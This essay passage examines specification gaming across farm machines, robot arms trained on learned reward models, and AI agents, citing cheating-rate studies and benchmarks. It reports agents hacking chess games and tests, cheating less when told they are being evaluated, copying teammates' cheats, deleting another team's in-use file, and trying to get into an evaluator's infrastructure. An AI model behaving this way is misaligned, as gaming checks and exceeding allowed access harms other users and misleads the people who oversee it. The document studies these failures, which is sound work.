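The evidence about sensors is good. The claim about omitted harms mixes two problems that need different fixes. Stronger optimisation does more damage only under some conditions. The conclusion still mostly holds, because delayed measurements and limits are useful even with a weak optimiser.

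Most of the farm cases involved poor proxies that people chose. The newer evidence is largely about specification gaming and comes from simulators, laboratory robots and software agents.

### How a robot knows it has succeeded

Robots often fail to detect whether they have finished even a short task. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models that take in images as well as text. Some agents completed the early steps and then lost control of the object, or stopped before reaching the physical state the task required. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes 31 exploratory runs with a four-legged robot at two indoor sites. The agent handled short instructions well but completed only three of six multi-stage tasks. It tended to lose track of its body and surroundings, and to assume, without checking, that a movement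 had worked.

These are plain errors, but they lead to specification failures when a developer scores the robot using its own estimate of the situation or another model's output from the camera images.

In *CriticHack*'s drawer experiment, researchers trained policies in a simulator to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran them on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table. Robometer is the learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from images.

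| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, repaired | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training against Robometer nearly tripled the rate at which the real robot arm opened the wrong drawer. This was specification gaming that carried over from the simulator to a physical machine.

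Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check whether the robot's success rate rises during training and whether the model can tell successes from failures. Neither check revealed the problem. The success rate rose, and in the simulator a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure hid this because most failures made little progress and scored very low.

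A simple formula explains why training made both outcomes more common. If training has to stay fairly close to the starting policy, the best it can do is reweight what that policy already does:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score / β)

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot opens the right drawer in 10% of attempts and scores 0.8 each time. It opens the wrong drawer in another 10% and scores 0.7, and in the remaining 80% it does nothing useful and scores 0.1. With β at 0.5, training raises the right drawer's share to 26% and the wrong drawer's to 22%. The wrong drawer's share grows even though the reward model scores the right one higher, because both mostly replace attempts that score far lower.

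Before training on a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used this rule to flag one of three layouts as likely to cause trouble. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout but not in the other two.

They also found a fix. Before Robometer scores the camera images, the program redraws them with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting place, so the robot earns nothing for moving the wrong drawer. This works well in a simulator, which can put a drawer back, but it relies on the instruction naming everything that should move. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that reward models of this kind can also score the same robot movement differently when someone rewords the instruction.

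The point about late results carries over less well, because many robots will give their operators much faster feedback than a sprayer does. The weeds in the Arkansas sprayer trial took three seasons to build up. A household robot can open a drawer in seconds, and if it breaks a cup, its owner will usually see that the same day.

### Slow harms and harms to other people

Some slow harms occur away from crops. Growing Produce's *Smart Tech* describes a plant nursery that used autonomous carts to carry plants and soil between work areas. The carts followed their paths so precisely that they carved ruts into the travel lanes, and the nursery had to reinforce the busiest lanes with expanded metal. The carts' route-following didn't account for wear on the ground. The nursery fixed the ruts because it could see them and bore the cost itself.

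Harms are harder to correct when the people causing them don't bear them. Farming pursued yield at the expense of soil, water and wildlife long before it used trained models, as fertiliser polluted rivers and heavy cultivation eroded soil. A model that maximises yield optimises the same proxy, but it could cause harm on a larger scale. If thousands of farms grow the same variety and follow the same software, one badly calibrated sensor model could lead all of them to overfertilise in the same season.

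As with the low sprayer setting, such a harm is a specification failure only if the operator would choose differently after seeing all the consequences. In that case, better measurement can help.

A grower might learn that nitrate from the farm is reaching a town's wells and carry on because fertiliser is cheap. The machine is then doing what the grower wants, so the town's dispute is with the grower. Specifying the grower's goal more accurately won't help the town, which needs a legal limit, a charge for leached nitrate or some say over what the machine maximises.

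People who promote farm machines have often blurred this distinction. In *Replacing humans with machines*, Baur and Iles studied archives on machines for cultivating and harvesting tomatoes, nuts, peaches and lettuce. Engineers and their supporters presented mechanisation as a victory of humans over nature. Baur and Iles argue that this concealed conflicts between people, particularly agribusiness, farmers and farm workers. A robot's specification can settle such a conflict in one side's favour without anyone mentioning the conflict.

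The same thing can happen in software. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 40.7% as causing no real damage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who complain aren't a random sample. Still, irreversible harm is probably more common when an agent acts on physical things, because crops like the sesame of Wu, the farmer in Chuzhou, can't be restored from a backup as many files can.

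### More optimisation of the same flawed reward

Experiments from before the current generation of AI models give good support to the claim that stronger optimisers do more damage. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward, then measured the true reward, which was not used in training.

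In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned less of the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One of the four used the traffic proxy that Laidlaw and colleagues also studied, which rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

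A trial with a small network would not have revealed this problem. Good results from a weaker robot controller therefore don't show that the reward is safe for a stronger one.

Some flawed rewards did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the reward was for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

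The kind of flaw seems to matter. Four of the nine rewards had the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, and larger networks did worse on only one of them. The other five used a different measure of the goal or covered only part of the system, and larger networks did worse on four of them. The sample is small, and one of the apparently harmless weightings lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer. But the simulated maize controllers fit the pattern, since doubling the nitrogen price did little damage and setting it to zero did a lot.

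Evidence from 2025 seemed to extend the trend to language models. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that the later o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve programming. Every model gamed the specification at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, while a larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect. These results suggest that training, rather than ability as such, is the main cause.

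### How often current agents cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that more capable models didn't cheat more often than less capable ones. In the tests, models had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a machine that wasn't the target. AISI concludes that a model's training, including its alignment training, has a large influence on cheating.

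Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the best scores were very low. The table shows nine of the 20 models, and some of its figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
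| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they cheat far less than several weaker ones. The exact order near the top is uncertain because Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is much too large to be chance.

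So the trend seen in 2022 and 2025 doesn't hold for newer or more capable models in general, though it may still hold when the reward stays the same. Pan and colleagues varied the optimiser's strength while keeping the same flawed reward, whereas Gray Swan compares products whose developers used different rewards and, in some cases, trained against cheating. A developer who repairs the reward while strengthening the optimiser can end up with a model that cheats less, but a farm-equipment company that installs a stronger optimiser without changing the reward shouldn't expect the same result.

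Low rates of cheating in tests may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial setting, so it's a reason for caution rather than proof that Fable 5.2 behaves worse when nobody is testing it. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test, since the same model scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's.

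Agents that work together may cheat much more than agents tested alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

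These were software agents, but the result matters for fleets of machines. Suppose a company's greenhouse agents share a log of settings that earned high scores. If one agent finds a vent position that makes a humidity sensor give false readings, the others would learn the trick from the log. Deleting the entry might not correct any agent that had already read it.

The risk depends on how much damage a robot does when it cheats, as well as how often it cheats. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging. A robot that cheats a tenth as often as its predecessor but does twenty times the damage each time does twice as much damage overall.

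### Limits and the people who adjust the machines

A limit is most reliable when the agent can't change it, as with the firmware cap on the potted cedar's pump. During one of AISI's evaluations, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

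People can't set limits against harms they haven't thought of, so someone also has to notice when the machine goes wrong. *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong* (Quinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that automation changes how farm work gets done without displacing workers, and that it still requires human knowledge.

Machines may need that knowledge because their specifications are poor and workers are making up for it. If a platform moves too fast for an old, uneven block of trees and the crew slows it down every morning, the farm's results will make the machine look better than it is. The manufacturer won't learn about the problem, and a farm that lays off the crew will discover it only after they are gone.

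But some adjustment of this kind is the right remedy, because a worker who can see the trees has better information than a designer in a factory, who can't know the slope, pruning or variety of every orchard. A specification written to cover them all would be enormous and still incomplete.

Records of the adjustments would help tell the two apart. If workers in most orchards make the same correction, the manufacturer should change the machine. If the corrections differ between orchards, they probably reflect local conditions, and the manufacturer should make the machine easy to adjust.

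Another option is to change the crop, as with the sweet peppers. Han Smits, director of the equipment maker Munckhof Fruit Tech Innovators, says in NXTGEN Hightech's *Open Field Cultivation* that the tree must adapt to the picking robot. This means making fruit positions, branches and rows more uniform. With less variation, a simple specification fits more of the cases the robot meets. But few people will rebuild their kitchen for a robot, so users will need to adjust household robots more.

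Workers can correct only what they can see. A crew will notice bruised apples within minutes, but it can't see weed seeds in the soil or nitrate below the roots. To correct those problems, the people in charge need measurements that arrive months or years later, and the power to change the machine's settings in response.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that these are ordinary engineering mistakes with a new name, and for most of the farm cases that is largely right. A person chose a low spray setting, a generous time window for mastitis alarms or a mower schedule, and could choose differently. This is a good reason not to describe these cases as evidence of AI misbehaving.

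But engineers ordinarily rely on tests to expose mistakes, and a specification failure can pass those tests. The drawer robot's success rate rose while its wrong-drawer rate nearly tripled, so a team that watched only the success rate would have approved it. The remedies, such as an independent measurement and a limit on the worst outcomes, are ordinary too. The objection therefore weakens the claim that AI creates a new kind of problem, but it doesn't change the practical advice.

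A second objection is that we can't learn anything about advanced AI from farm machines because they optimise too weakly. A sprayer with a fixed threshold can't search for a loophole. Even the best general-purpose models are still clumsy in the physical world. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of 13 embodied AI systems, the top-ranked system, Claude Fable 5.2, physically succeeded on 13 of its 60 tasks. For now, a robot's failure is more likely to come from incompetence than from gaming its specification.

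The farm cases don show how often a strong embodied optimiser would game its reward, and nobody should use them to estimate that. They are better evidence of what people leave out of a specification, because the herbicide figures omitted the seedbank regardless of the optimiser. Weak optimisers can game their rewards too. After training against Robometer, the real arm opened the right drawer in fewer than one trial in five, but it had still learned to open the wrong one.

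The most promising objection is that models which understand what people mean don't need an exact specification. Understanding seems to help. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Gray Swan's lowest rates suggest that training can go further.

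Yet eight of the 22 models passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four models those instructions increased cheating. These models had been given the rules, though some may have misunderstood them. Asking models afterwards about what they did isn't a reliable safeguard, since the models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A model that knows the goal may also lack the skill to reach it, as the language models in SlowLab's greenhouses showed.

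If future models overcame all of this and did exactly what their operators meant, far fewer machines would fail their owners, and exact reward formulas would matter much less. But the town with nitrate in its wells would be no better off, because the model would still carry out the grower's decision to keep fertilising.
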